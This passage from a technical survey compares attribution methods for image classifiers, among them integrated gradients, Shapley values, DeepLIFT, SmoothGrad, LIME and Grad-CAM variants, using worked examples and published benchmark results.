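| max(0, x₁ − x₂) at (1, 0.5) | 0.5, −0.5 | 1, −0.5 | 1, −0.5 | 3/4, −1/4 |

Integrated gradients equals the Shapley values whenever the output is linear in each pixel with the others held fixed, as in x₁x₂. The average output over random masks then equals the output for the average of the masked images, and the output's slope with respect to a pixel stays constant as that pixel changes. The two methods also agree when the output is a sum of functions of single pixels, even nonlinear ones, because both methods assign each pixel the change in its own function.

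The saturated function meets neither condition, but the methods agree on it because the two pixels play identical roles and have equal values, so each must receive half of the total. The two methods average quite different quantities. In Owen's formula, revealing x₁ changes the output only if x₂ is still hidden, so its average effect is 1 − t. In integrated gradients, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second.

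For the first function, the faded image is (t, 0.5t), and the ReLU turns on at t = ⅔. For the remaining third of the line, both slopes are 1, so the scores are 1 × ⅓ and 0.5 × ⅓. The Shapley values are equal because neither pixel produces any output alone, and together they produce 0.5.

The two methods also differ on the term x₁x₂². Integrated gradients divides it in proportion to the exponents, so x₂ gets twice as much as x₁, whereas Shapley values divide it equally. Similar differences appear when pixels are grouped into regions. For the product x₁x₂x₃ with all three pixels equal to 1, both methods give each pixel ⅓. If the first two pixels form one region, their integrated gradients still add up to ⅔, but the region's Shapley value is ½. Adding up integrated gradients over each of LIME's superpixels therefore doesn't generally give the superpixels' Shapley values, even when the two methods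 agree on every pixel.

### Why theory doesn't choose between them

Sundararajan and colleagues justified integrated gradients with axioms because they could not find an experiment that distinguished a bad attribution method from a badly behaved classifier or from artefacts in the altered images. Shapley values computed with a fixed replacement image also satisfy most of these axioms. For each method, Sundararajan and Najmi identified one condition that distinguishes it from the other.

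Integrated gradients satisfies proportionality. If the output depends only on the sum of the pixel values and the replacement is zero, the scores are proportional to the pixel values, which is why the first function in the table gives ⅓ and ⅙. Shapley values satisfy demand monotonicity, which means that if raising a pixel never lowers the output, raising it can't lower its score. Integrated gradients can violate this. Take min(x₁, x₂) with x₂ = 1. When x₁ rises from 0.5 to 5, its integrated gradient falls from 0.5 to 0, because x₂ is now the smaller value along the whole line. Its Shapley value rises from 0.25 to 0.5. (The paper prints Shapley values of 2.5 and −1.5 for the point (5, 1), but both should be ½.)

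Neither condition is obviously more important for explaining images. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between the two results for a minimum "somewhat subjective". In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note that later papers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and give four sets of axioms that do single out integrated gradients within a class of methods. None of these results shows that integrated gradients closely approximates Shapley values.

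### Networks without bias terms

For some networks, one gradient gives the whole integral. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, prove this for networks built from linear layers, ReLUs and common pooling layers, provided that no layer adds a constant (a bias term). Multiplying the input of such a network by a positive number α multiplies every value inside it by α. No ReLU input changes sign and no pooling maximum moves, so

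f(αx) = αf(x).

Differentiating both sides with respect to x(i) shows that the gradient at αx equals the gradient at x. If the replacement image is all zeros (which is not necessarily black), every image on the line is αx for some α, so the average gradient is the gradient at x. Integrated gradients then equals gradient × input, which takes one backward pass.

The proof also covers functions for which f(αx) = αᵏf(x). For these functions, integrated gradients equals gradient × input divided by k. The product of two pixels has k = 2, so its gradient × input scores of 1 and 1 become ½ and ½.

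Hesse and colleagues trained three networks on ImageNet, each with and without bias terms. The table shows how often the correct class ranked in the top five and how far gradient × input differed from integrated gradients.

| Network | Top-5 accuracy, with → without biases | Mean relative difference, with → without biases |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% → 78.54% | 79.0% → 1.2% |
| VGG-16 | 90.44% → 90.25% | 97.8% → 0.4% |
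| ResNet-50 variant | 92.56% → 91.12% | 93.8% → 0.0% |

The remaining differences come from the numerical integration. Hesse and colleagues call the loss of accuracy marginal, which is fair for VGG-16, but ResNet-50's error rate rose by about a fifth, from 7.44 to 8.88 per cent. On ordinary networks, gradient × input is a poor substitute for integrated gradients because the two methods' maps differ greatly.

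The shortcut doesn't apply to every existing classifier. Batch normalisation adds constants at test time, and the attention layers and layer normalisation in vision transformers don't scale with their input. Deleting the biases from a trained network would change its predictions, so the user has to train a new network without them. The bias-free network's logits are proportional to the image's contrast, measured from the zero image, so they can't saturate as the whole image fades in. When Hesse and colleagues reduced the contrast of test images, AlexNet's accuracy fell sharply, while the bias-free version's accuracy stayed the same.

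Removing the biases doesn't make gradient × input equal to occlusion or Shapley values either. The last function in the table above has no bias term, and gradient × input equals integrated gradients. Both attribute 1 to x₁, but occluding x₁ lowers the output by only 0.5, and the Shapley value of x₁ is ¾.

### Many replacement images

With a black replacement image, integrated gradients neglects dark pixels, just as gradient × input does. Expected gradients reduces this bias by averaging integrated gradients over many replacement images, usually taken from the training data. *Interpreting Cosmological Information from Neural Networks in the Hydrodynamic Universe* (2025) writes it as

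EG(i) = E[(x(i) − v(i)) × ∫₀¹ g(i, t) dt],

where the average runs over replacement images v. The scores add up to f(x) minus the average output for the replacement images. In practice, the method draws a random replacement image and a random t for each gradient, so it needs no separate integral for each image.

The paper calls the method GradientSHAP and suggests that the averaging captures interactions between features. The averaging accounts for uncertainty about the replacement, but each term still divides interactions as integrated gradients does. As the number of samples grows, the method converges to an average of integrated gradients, which can differ from the average of the Shapley values.

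*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) describes a version that also adds random noise to the input. It states that the link to Shapley values assumes that features are independent and that the classifier is approximately linear between the replacement and the input. Neither assumption fits photographs well. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, and many ReLUs can switch on or off along the straight line between two photographs, where the blended images look like double exposures.

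Accuracy also depends on the number of samples. Hesse and colleagues found that expected gradients and integrated gradients both converged after about 128 gradients. With a single sample, expected gradients is as fast as gradient × input, but its scores no longer sum to the correct total. In an experiment on medical survey data, where training used the attributions, expected gradients needed about 32 samples to match the result of one gradient on a bias-free network.

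### Finite differences passed back through the network

DeepLIFT uses one replacement image but avoids averaging over a line. It runs the network on x and on v and stores the values at every unit. During the backward pass, it replaces the slope of each activation function with the ratio

(change in the unit's output) / (change in the unit's input),

where both changes are measured between v and x. Ancona and colleagues show that this "Rescale" version of DeepLIFT can be computed by ordinary backpropagation with these ratios in place of the usual derivatives. Multiplying the result by x − v gives the scores.

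For max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), the input to the ReLU rises from −1 to 0.5 and its output rises from 0 to 0.5. The ratio of output change to input change is 0.5/1.5 = ⅓, and the scores are ⅓ and ⅙, the same as for integrated gradients. The saturated function equals 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂). Its ReLU input falls from 1 to −1 and its output falls from 1 to 0, so the ratio is ½ and each pixel scores ½. With a single ReLU, the ratio equals the average slope along the line.

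With several layers, the average of a product of slopes is not generally the product of their averages, so DeepLIFT only approximates integrated gradients. Ancona and colleagues found that the two were usually close, especially for simple models, but that DeepLIFT failed on recurrent networks that multiply signals together, where its scores no longer add up to the change in the output. Vision transformers also multiply signals in their attention layers, so DeepLIFT's rule needs changes before it can be used on them.

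DeepLIFT can also give different scores for networks that compute the same function. An example from Sundararajan and colleagues consists of two networks:

- A(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))
- B(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

Networks A and B always give the same output for the same input. At the input (3, 1), with zeros as the replacement values, DeepLIFT gives scores of 1.5 and −0.5 for A but 2 and −1 for B. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both, because gradients depend only on the function a network computes.

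DeepSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee proposed together with the name SHAP, combines Shapley values for small parts of a network by passing them back in a similar way. *Shapley Explanation Networks* (2021) reports that it needs one extra backward pass after the forward pass. Sundararajan and Najmi object that Shapley values for the parts don't combine into Shapley values for the whole. For example, if a network computes x₁x₂x₃, and every pixel equals 1 and is replaced by 0, the true Shapley values are ⅓ each. DeepSHAP gives ¼, ¼ and ½ if the network computes the product as (x₁x₂)x₃, but ½, ¼ and ¼ if it computes it as x₁(x₂x₃). DeepSHAP is exact only in special cases, such as linear networks.

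### The choice of path

Completeness holds for any smooth path from the replacement image to the original, not just a straight line, but the scores depend on the path. In the first example, each pixel's score can be anything from 0 to 0.5. If x₁ rises to its full value before x₂ starts to rise, the ReLU turns on only while x₂ is rising, so x₂ receives the whole 0.5 and x₁ receives nothing. The reverse order gives the whole 0.5 to x₁. The Shapley values are the average of these two results, or 0.25 for each pixel.

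Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line as the simplest path and the only single path that always treats symmetric pixels equally. They also point out that the mixtures of original and replaced pixels used for Shapley values may look nothing like the training data. The images along the straight line are faded copies of the photograph that keep its shapes, though very dark copies may also be unusual inputs.

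Zhuo and Ge (2024), in *IG²*, object to the usual black replacement and straight path. With a black replacement, the map neglects the black parts of a Doberman and highlights the white background instead. Much of a straight path can also lie in regions where the class score hardly changes, and the gradients there add noise to the map. Earlier methods changed the replacement, the path, or both. Blur IG follows a gradually blurred image, and Guided IG first changes the pixels with the smallest derivatives.

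IG² uses the classifier to build both the path and the replacement image. It picks a reference image from another class and changes the original in small steps, so that the activations in the network's second-to-last layer move closer to those of the reference. The resulting images form the path, and the last one is the replacement image. IG² then accumulates the gradients of the original class score along this path. Each pixel's score is a sum of products of two gradients, that of the class score and that of the distance to the reference.

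This avoids choosing a replacement colour by hand, but the user must still choose a reference image, a layer, a step size and a number of steps. The search also resembles how attackers create adversarial examples, which are images with small changes designed to fool a classifier. Sundararajan and colleagues had warned that replacement images of this kind can add artefacts to the map.

Zhuo and Ge report that IG² gives better attributions than earlier methods on photographs, handwritten digits and several other kinds of data. These results show how useful the maps are, but not that IG² estimates Shapley values more closely, because it compares the original with a different replacement image and follows a path chosen to change the network's activations quickly. A black replacement image is still the better choice for approximating Shapley values for black patches.

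### Comparisons on images

*Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values Approximation* (2019) compared how accurately several fast attribution methods estimate Shapley values in deep networks, using three datasets. It reported that no thorough test of this was previously known, and that exact calculation is feasible only up to about 20 to 25 features. More recent image studies often include both kinds of method but compare them on criteria other than how accurately they estimate Shapley values.

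Ma, Yang and Townsend (2026), in *Spectral-Spatial Interpretation*, tested integrated gradients, DeepSHAP and KernelSHAP on bird photographs and satellite images. They divided each image into a grid and scored each colour or infrared channel in each cell as a separate player, which gave between 384 and 832 players. Their own method hides channels in one cell at a time, leaves the rest of the image intact and uses Shapley values to divide the effect of occluding the cell among its channels. The channel scores in each cell therefore add up to exactly that effect.

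This method did better than the other three on deletion and insertion tests for all three datasets, with both average and zero replacement values. On the satellite images of burn scars, it also did better than a sampled relative of the Shapley value that averages over other cells being hidden, and it needed only about 6 per cent as many evaluations. The deletion test probably favours this method, because the test starts by removing channels from an intact image, which is close to what the method measures. Sampling error may also have hurt KernelSHAP, because there were hundreds of players. Ma and colleagues did not report how closely integrated gradients or DeepSHAP matched the sampled Shapley values, so their ranking can't show which approximates Shapley values better.

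Dividing an image into a 4 × 4 grid makes it practical to compute exact Shapley values for the cells. This requires running the classifier on all 65,536 sets of visible cells, about a third more forward passes than single-pixel occlusion needs. Comparing the exact values with the integrated gradients summed over each cell would measure the approximation error for one image, including the part that comes from grouping pixels.

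## How do gradients averaged over noisy copies relate to LIME and random masking?

Like integrated gradients, SmoothGrad averages many gradients, but it takes them at random points around the photograph and needs no replacement image. This average equals the slope from regressing the classifier's output on the noise. LIME computes a similar slope from partly hidden images. SmoothGrad is equivalent to one variant of LIME, but it is much more loosely related to standard LIME and to RISE.

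### Noise level and number of copies

SmoothGrad makes n copies of an image, adds independent, normally distributed noise to every colour value in each copy, and averages the gradients computed at the noisy copies. Its two settings are n and the standard deviation of the noise, σ, usually given as a share of the range between the image's lowest and highest values. *SmoothGrad* reports visual comparisons of maps for Google's Inception v3 network, in which 10 to 20 per cent noise gave the best balance between a sharp map and the structure of the image, and the maps changed little beyond 50 copies.

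The paper motivates the averaging with an experiment on a single pixel. The experiment changes a photograph in small steps towards a noisy copy that people can't distinguish from the original. The network classifies the image correctly at every step, but the derivatives for the pixel's three colour channels fluctuate strongly. The paper conjectures that these fluctuations are meaningless and that a local average of the derivatives is more informative.

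Noise at the recommended level does little to fix saturation. In the earlier example min(1, x₁ + x₂) at (1, 1), the slope is nonzero only when the two noisy values sum to less than 1. With σ = 0.2, this happens in about one copy in 5,000, so averaging 50 copies would almost always give both pixels a score of zero. With σ = 1, the average slope is 0.24, but noise that strong would make most photographs unrecognisable.

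### The average gradient as a regression slope

Take a single pixel and let φ(z) be the density of the noise. For a normal distribution with mean zero, φ′(z) = −zφ(z)/σ². Integration by parts moves the derivative from the classifier to the density:

E[f′(x + z)] = ∫ f′(x + z)φ(z) dz = −∫ f(x + z)φ′(z) dz = **E[z × f(x + z)] / σ².**

The boundary term vanishes because a network's logit grows far more slowly than the density shrinks. The same steps work for each colour value of an image when the others are noisy too. This result is a form of Stein's lemma.

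The right-hand side is the slope from a regression of f(x + z) on z, which is their covariance divided by the variance of z. The noise has a mean of zero, so the covariance is E[z × f(x + z)], and the variance is σ². Because the noise values are independent, one regression on all the pixels gives the same slopes as a separate regression for each pixel when the number of samples is large.

For max(0, x) at x = 0, both sides of the equation equal 0.5. The gradient is 1 when the noise z is positive and 0 when it is negative, so its average is 0.5. The product z × max(0, z) equals z² for the half of the samples where z is positive and 0 for the rest, so its average is σ²/2, and dividing by σ² gives 0.5.

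One could therefore estimate SmoothGrad without gradients by running the classifier on noisy copies of the image, multiplying each output by the noise added to that copy, averaging the products and dividing by the noise variance σ².

### LIME with continuous noise

Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, used this identity to connect SmoothGrad to a variant of LIME called C-LIME. C-LIME adds Gaussian noise to the features instead of switching them on and off, weights all samples equally and fits an ordinary linear regression. The paper proves that the expected scores from both methods equal the inverse of the noise's covariance matrix multiplied by the covariance between the noisy input and the output.

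The equivalence between SmoothGrad and the regression slope is stated for any function, but it requires a continuous one. If the output jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0, its slope is zero on both sides, so SmoothGrad gives zero, while the regression slope there is 0.4/σ. Neural networks built from the usual layers are continuous, so the equivalence holds for them.

Agarwal and colleagues also proved that the expected maps of two similar images are similar. The difference between the maps is at most 0.8 times the distance between the images times the largest gradient, divided by σ, so more noise makes the maps more stable. Their stated bound uses 0.5 instead of 0.8, which is too low. For the function |x|, the largest gradient is 1, and the averaged gradient changes at a rate of 0.8/σ at zero.

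SmoothGrad needs far fewer samples than C-LIME. Agarwal and colleagues derive a sufficient number of samples for each method. For SmoothGrad, it grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, d, while for C-LIME it has an additional factor of d. SmoothGrad needs fewer because each backward pass returns a slope for every colour value, whereas each forward pass used by C-LIME returns only one number. For a 224 × 224 colour image, C-LIME's regression has 150,528 slopes and an intercept, so it has no unique solution with fewer than 150,529 samples.

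Agarwal and colleagues tested small two-layer networks on simulated data with two features, company bankruptcy records with 15, and online shopping records with 11. The two methods' scores nearly matched after about 100 samples. They converged faster with less noise, although the theoretical number of samples C-LIME needs rises as the noise approaches zero. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this discrepancy to their worst-case analysis. Because the data had at most 15 features, the experiments provide little evidence about how many samples an image needs.

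### What LIME converges to on images

Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, derived the scores that standard LIME approaches as the number of samples grows. By default, LIME's image version fills each hidden superpixel with its own average colour and gives every superpixel an even chance of staying visible. If all samples have equal weight, the score of superpixel j approaches

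**LIME(j) = E[f when j is visible] − E[f when j is hidden].**

This is the average effect of occluding a superpixel while about half of the others are also hidden. In Owen's formula, it is the effect at t = ½, whereas the Shapley value averages over all t. The same difference determines the ranking in RISE, so LIME and RISE would rank the superpixels identically if RISE used unsmoothed masks made from the same superpixels, filled hidden superpixels the same way, and gave each one an even chance of being visible.

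LIME's weights are meant to favour samples close to the original image, but at the default setting they have little effect on this average. A sample with 40 per cent of its superpixels hidden gets a weight of 0.67, and one with 60 per cent hidden gets 0.34. With 60 superpixels, however, most samples have close to half of them hidden, so weighting lowers the average share hidden only from 50 to about 49 per cent. The explanation, though called "local", therefore describes the classifier's behaviour on images with about half their content missing.

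Garreau and Mardaoui show that, for a linear classifier, LIME's score for a superpixel is the sum of w(i) × (x(i) − v(i)) over its pixels. This sum also equals the exact occlusion effect and the one-gradient estimate.

Their second example is a detector that returns 1 if every pixel in a given shape is bright and 0 otherwise. If a detected shape spans p superpixels and hidden superpixels are replaced with black, each of the p superpixels scores about 1/2^(p−1). Garreau and Mardaoui describe this as an even division of importance, but the scores don't generally add up to the output. With five superpixels, each scores about 1/16, for a total of about 5/16. The Shapley values are 1/5 each, and occluding any one of the five lowers the output from 1 to 0, which gives it an occlusion score of 1. The superpixels of a widely spread shape can therefore score close to zero in a LIME map, even though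 the detector depends on nothing else.

### LIME and summed integrated gradients

Garreau and Mardaoui then replaced the classifier with a linear approximation and applied their formula for linear classifiers to it. To avoid saturation, they set the approximation's slopes to the gradients averaged over images between the photograph and its replacement. A superpixel's score is then the sum of its pixels' integrated gradients.

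They compared these sums with LIME on 1,000 images each from CIFAR-10 (32 × 32 pixels) and ImageNet. The table shows how much the two methods' lists of highest-scoring superpixels overlap, calculated as the number of superpixels on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

| Images and network | Top 5 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1 layer | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 layers | 0.81 | 0.85 |
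| CIFAR-10, 8 layers | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-10, 12 layers | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| ImageNet, MobileNetV2 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet121 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| ImageNet, Inception v3 | 0.35 | 0.36 |

Random choices among 60 superpixels would give overlaps of about 0.05 and 0.09. An overlap of 0.35 means that the methods share two or three of their top five superpixels, which is useful agreement given that 20 gradients replace LIME's 1,000 forward passes. The scores differed considerably, so the sums are a rough guide to which superpixels LIME would highlight but not to the scores it would give them. The tables don't include the overlap between two LIME runs on the same image, so some of the disagreement may be LIME's sampling error.

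### Where on-off masks break the link

Stein's lemma requires normal noise, so it does not cover on-off masks. With those masks, the regression slope is an average difference between two outputs, which need not resemble the slope at a given image along the way. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, give the example of a pixel with value x = 1 and a model whose output is sin(2πx). Removing the pixel leaves the output at zero, so every on-off method gives it a score of zero, although the slope at x = 1 is 2π. Garreau and Mardaoui give the reverse example of a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Its output changes only in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and all gradient methods return a blank map, but LIME still measures the jumps.

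Convolutional networks are less extreme than either example, but noise and masks also give them very different images. With 15 per cent noise, the average noise over the 2,523 colour values of a 29 × 29 patch has a standard deviation of only 0.3 per cent. Noisy copies are therefore grainy but almost never darken or brighten a whole patch, whereas a grey square changes all the values under it together. Predicting the square's effect from SmoothGrad's slopes means extrapolating far beyond the noisy copies used to compute them.

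### A common framework for local fits

Han and colleagues describe eight methods as linear fits to the classifier. Each changes the input at random and chooses the linear function that best matches the classifier over those changes. The methods differ in the changes they make and in whether they match the classifier's outputs or its gradients. Sarpong and Commey similarly treat the perturbation distribution as the assumption that determines what counts as "local" for LIME, occlusion and RISE.

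The table applies the framework to two functions of three pixels. Each pixel equals 1, and the replacement value is zero. Each number in the table is the score of one pixel. SmoothGrad and C-LIME use σ = 0.2, and LIME uses equal weights.

| Method | Change to the image | Fit matches | min(1, x₁ + x₂ + x₃) | x₁x₂x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Noise, shrinking to zero | Gradients | 0 | 1 |
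| SmoothGrad | Noise | Gradients | Nearly 0 | 1 |
| C-LIME | Noise | Outputs | Nearly 0 | 1 |
| Gradient × input | Fading by a factor near 1 | Gradients | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | Fading by any factor from 0 to 1 | Gradients | ⅓ | ⅓ |
| Occlusion | Removing one pixel at a time | Drops in output | 0 | 1 |
| LIME | Removing random sets | Outputs | ¼ | ¼ |
| KernelSHAP | Removing sets, with Shapley weights | Outputs | ⅓ | ⅓ |

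For integrated gradients, Han and colleagues multiply the whole image by one random factor in their main table but give each feature its own factor in their proof. With separate factors, each pixel in the product would score ¼ instead of ⅓. The proof works if all features share one factor and the derivatives are still taken feature by feature. Occlusion also matches the framework only loosely, because each removal determines one score by itself, so there is nothing to fit.

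Han and colleagues prove a "no free lunch" theorem. However well a linear function fits the classifier under one set of changes, its worst error under some other set is at least as large as that of the best linear fit to the whole classifier. The proof builds this other set to include the input where the fit is worst. It therefore confirms that no linear fit works everywhere, but it doesn't estimate the error for a grey patch.

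They recommend methods that recover the weights w when the classifier is linear. For continuous inputs such as pixels, this means choosing SmoothGrad or the plain gradient over occlusion and integrated gradients, which return w × x. The advice suits a user who wants to know how the output responds to small changes, but a user who wants to know what removing a pixel would do needs w × x.

Han and colleagues experimented on tables of life expectancy and home loans, with 20 and 24 features. On a network trained to predict life expectancy, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient gave similar scores, and the five methods that return w × x for a linear classifier formed a second group. When the features that each method ranked lowest were altered, the second group did best if the features were set to zero, and the first group did best if noise was added, so the choice of test can decide which method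 appears better.

The five methods in the second group probably won't be as similar on image classifiers. They agree exactly on a linear model, and the life-expectancy networks appear to have been nearly linear, because their test errors were only 16 to 17 per cent below that of a linear regression.

A linear fit's scores also don't show how well it fits. LIME's fit to x₁x₂x₃, for example, gives three scores of ¼ but accounts for only 43 per cent of the variance in the output. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues more generally that a single local explanation of a complex model allows no conclusions about its decision function, unless one can also assume that the function is simple or the explanation is locally stable. Reporting the share of variance explained alongside a LIME map would at least show how closely the linear fit matches the classifier's output on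 the masked images.

### SmoothTaylor

SmoothTaylor combines noisy copies with the Taylor expansion. Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution*, expand the output around each noisy copy y and use the expansion to estimate the output at the original image x. A pixel's score is the average of

(x(i) − y(i)) × (the derivative at y).

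The paper presents the method as a bridge between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad that avoids a fixed replacement image. The pixel difference varies from copy to copy and is part of the average, unlike in integrated gradients.

SmoothTaylor's expected score for a pixel is −σ² times the average second derivative with respect to that pixel. This follows from applying Stein's lemma again, this time to the derivative, because x(i) − y(i) is the noise with its sign reversed. The score therefore measures how much the output curves, and the expected map for a linear classifier is blank. For max(0, x) at x = 0, where the output bends upwards, the expected score is −0.4σ. Goh and colleagues write that the scores loosely satisfy completeness because the output is almost the same at the copies as at the original image. For the same reason, the scores add up to roughly zero, not f(x).

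Goh and colleagues used 100 to 200 copies, so the noise doesn't average out completely. For a linear classifier and 150 copies, each score is the pixel's weight times a random number whose typical size is about 0.08σ. They take absolute values, which turns these scores into a grainy version of the plain gradient map.

The SmoothTaylor paper compares its method with integrated gradients on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using DenseNet121 and ResNet-152. One test replaced the highest-scoring 15 × 15 regions with random noise, one after another, and measured how fast the output fell. Another measured how smooth the maps were. The paper reports that SmoothTaylor did better on both, especially when the noise level was tuned for each image. The replacement test ranks regions by their average absolute score, so the remaining traces of the plain gradient may account for part of the result. It gives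 no evidence that the scores estimate the effect of removing a region.

### Gradients from forward passes alone

The regression identity also makes it possible to estimate gradients for a closed model that returns only its outputs. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Forward Learning for Gradient-based Black-box Saliency Map Generation*, use the estimate

g(i) ≈ (1/(nσ²)) Σ f(x + z) × z(i),

where the sum runs over n noisy copies. They insert it into gradient-based methods such as integrated gradients, and demonstrate it on GPT-Vision, a closed model from OpenAI. Its expected value is the SmoothGrad map, which approaches the plain gradient as the noise shrinks.

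The difficulty is random error, which comes partly from the size of the output itself. If f(x) is 10 and σ is 0.1, this part of the error is about 100 for each sample, however small the slopes are. Subtracting f(x) from every output removes this part and leaves the expected value unchanged, because the noise averages to zero.

A second source of random error remains, because the noise in the other pixels also changes the output. For a linear classifier and a 224 × 224 colour image, reducing the random error in one derivative to the size of a typical derivative takes about 150,000 forward passes, while exact occlusion of every pixel, one at a time, takes only 50,176.

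To reduce the error, Zhang and colleagues add noise only inside a randomly placed rectangle. This removes the disturbance from pixels outside the rectangle, but each pixel receives noise in fewer samples. For a linear classifier whose slopes are spread evenly over the image, the two effects cancel. Any advantage must therefore come from non-linearity, for example because the classifier still recognises an image that is noisy in only one place.

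Changing all the pixels of a region together reduces the number of unknown slopes. With 60 superpixels, the regression needs at least 61 samples rather than 150,529. LIME hides whole superpixels, so it is more practical for a closed model than estimating a gradient for every pixel.

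## Can the removal of internal feature maps be estimated from gradients?

Perturbation methods can also alter feature maps inside the network instead of the image. Each convolutional layer produces a set of feature maps, or channels, and each channel shows where one learned pattern appears. In VGG-16, the last convolutional layer has 512 channels of 14 × 14 values. Setting one channel to zero and rerunning the later layers shows how much the class score drops without that pattern. One gradient can estimate this drop for all 512 channels at once.

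Zero is a more natural replacement value for a feature map than grey is for an image. After a ReLU, a zero activation means that the layer didn't detect the map's pattern at that position, which is common in ordinary photographs.

### One run per channel

Desai and Ramaswamy (2020), in *Ablation-CAM*, use the measured drops as weights for a heatmap. CAM stands for class activation mapping, a family of methods that build heatmaps from weighted sums of feature maps. Ablation-CAM works as follows:

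1. Run the network on the image and store the class score and the feature maps of a late layer.
2. Set one channel to zero, run the remaining layers and record the drop in the class score. Repeat this for every channel.
3. Divide each drop by a measure of size, such as the sum of the channel's activations, to get the channel's weight.
4. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add up the results.
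5. Set negative totals to zero and enlarge the map to the size of the image.

Fu, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Axiom-based Grad-CAM*, measured 0.735 seconds per image for Ablation-CAM on VGG-16 and 0.021 seconds for Grad-CAM, which makes Ablation-CAM 35 times slower. Part of this gap may come from the implementation, because Ablation-CAM only needs to rerun the fully connected layers. Running those 512 times, once for each feature map, takes about as many multiplications as four runs of the whole network.

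*Score-CAM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) perturbs the image instead. It enlarges each channel's feature map to the size of the image, scales it to run from 0 to 1 and multiplies the image by it, so that mainly the regions where the channel is active stay visible. The class score for this masked image, minus the score for a baseline image, determines the channel's weight. The method resembles RISE but uses the network's own feature maps in place of random masks, and it needs a full forward pass for every channel.

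Score-CAM therefore measures a region's contribution on its own, which can differ greatly from the drop in output when that region is removed. In the earlier example min(1, x₁ + x₂), either pixel alone produces the full output of 1, but removing either one changes nothing. The published algorithm also passes the scores through a softmax across the channels, which makes every weight positive, so a channel that counts against the class still adds to the heatmap, though with a small weight.

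### Gradient × activation

The gradient estimate follows from the Taylor expansion used for pixels, with the feature maps as the input and zero as the replacement value. Let A(k, p) be the activation of channel k at position p, and let G(k, p) be the derivative of the class score with respect to that activation. Switching off channel k lowers each of its activations by A(k, p), so

**estimated drop for channel k = Σ G(k, p) × A(k, p), summed over all positions p.**

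The estimate takes one forward pass and a backward pass that stops at the chosen layer. It should be more accurate than the same estimate for pixels because fewer non-linear steps follow the layer. Of VGG-16's millions of ReLUs, only 8,192 come after the last convolutional layer's output.

Molchanov and colleagues use the same estimate to rank a network's filters for pruning, which deletes the least useful ones to make the network smaller and faster. Attribution patching, a version of this estimate used in language model research, approximates the effect of replacing an internal activation with the one from a different prompt.

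### Averaging before or after multiplying

*Grad-CAM* uses the gradient differently. It averages G(k, p) over all positions and uses that average as the channel's weight. The weighted feature maps then go through the same steps as in Ablation-CAM. XGrad-CAM, the method that Fu and colleagues propose, gives more weight to the gradient where the channel is more active:

- Grad-CAM weight = Σ G(k, p) / n, where n is the number of positions
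- XGrad-CAM weight = Σ G(k, p)A(k, p) / Σ A(k, p)

In XGrad-CAM, channel k adds a total of Σ G(k, p)A(k, p) to the heatmap, which equals the estimated drop. XGrad-CAM is therefore Ablation-CAM with the first-order estimate in place of the measured drop, provided that Ablation-CAM divides each drop by the sum of the channel's activations. In Grad-CAM, the channel's total is its average gradient times its summed activation. This differs from the estimated drop by n times the covariance of gradient and activation across positions, so the two are equal if gradient and activation are uncorrelated.

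For example, a channel might have two positions, with activations of 4 and 1. The pattern counts as evidence for the class at the first position, where the gradient is 1, and against it at the second, where the gradient is −1. If the class score is linear in both activations, switching off the channel lowers the score by exactly 4 − 1 = 3.

| Method | Channel weight | Map at position 1 | Map at position 2 | Total |
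|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.6 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 3 |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.6 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 3 |
| Gradient × activation at each position | none | 4 | −1 | 3 |

The two gradients cancel in Grad-CAM's average, so the channel disappears from the map. XGrad-CAM and Ablation-CAM get the total right but distribute it wrongly across positions. They give the second position a positive score, although removing the activation there would raise the class score by 1. Any method that uses a single weight per channel has this limitation.

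*Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning* (2021) raises the related objection that Grad-CAM can violate the dummy axiom when gradients vary over positions. This axiom requires a score of zero for any feature that doesn't affect the output. If the gradients in the example were 1 and 0, Grad-CAM would give the second position a score of 0.5 instead of 0, and XGrad-CAM would give it 0.8. To fix this, the paper applies integrated gradients to each position of the feature maps.

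The problem disappears in networks such as ResNet-50, where the last feature maps go through global average pooling and then a single linear layer. Pooling replaces each feature map with its mean, so every position in a channel has the same gradient. Fu and colleagues prove that Grad-CAM, XGrad-CAM and their version of Ablation-CAM then assign the same weights as one another. The estimated drops are also exact, because the logit is linear in the feature maps.

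A later comparison fits this result. *FAME* (Zhang and Günther, 2026) tested Grad-CAM against HiResCAM, which keeps the product of gradient and activation at each position (last row of the table), on ImageNet photographs. In two kinds of test at three settings each, the two methods' scores differed by at most 0.0001.

### Agreement on VGG-16

In VGG-16, fully connected layers follow the last feature maps, so the gradient varies with position and the methods give different weights. Fu and colleagues measured how much the class score drops when each channel is removed, using the ImageNet validation images, and compared this drop with the total that each method assigns to the channel. The first error in the table is the sum of the absolute differences over all channels, divided by the sum of the absolute drops. The second is the gap between the whole map's total and the class score, as a share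 of that score.

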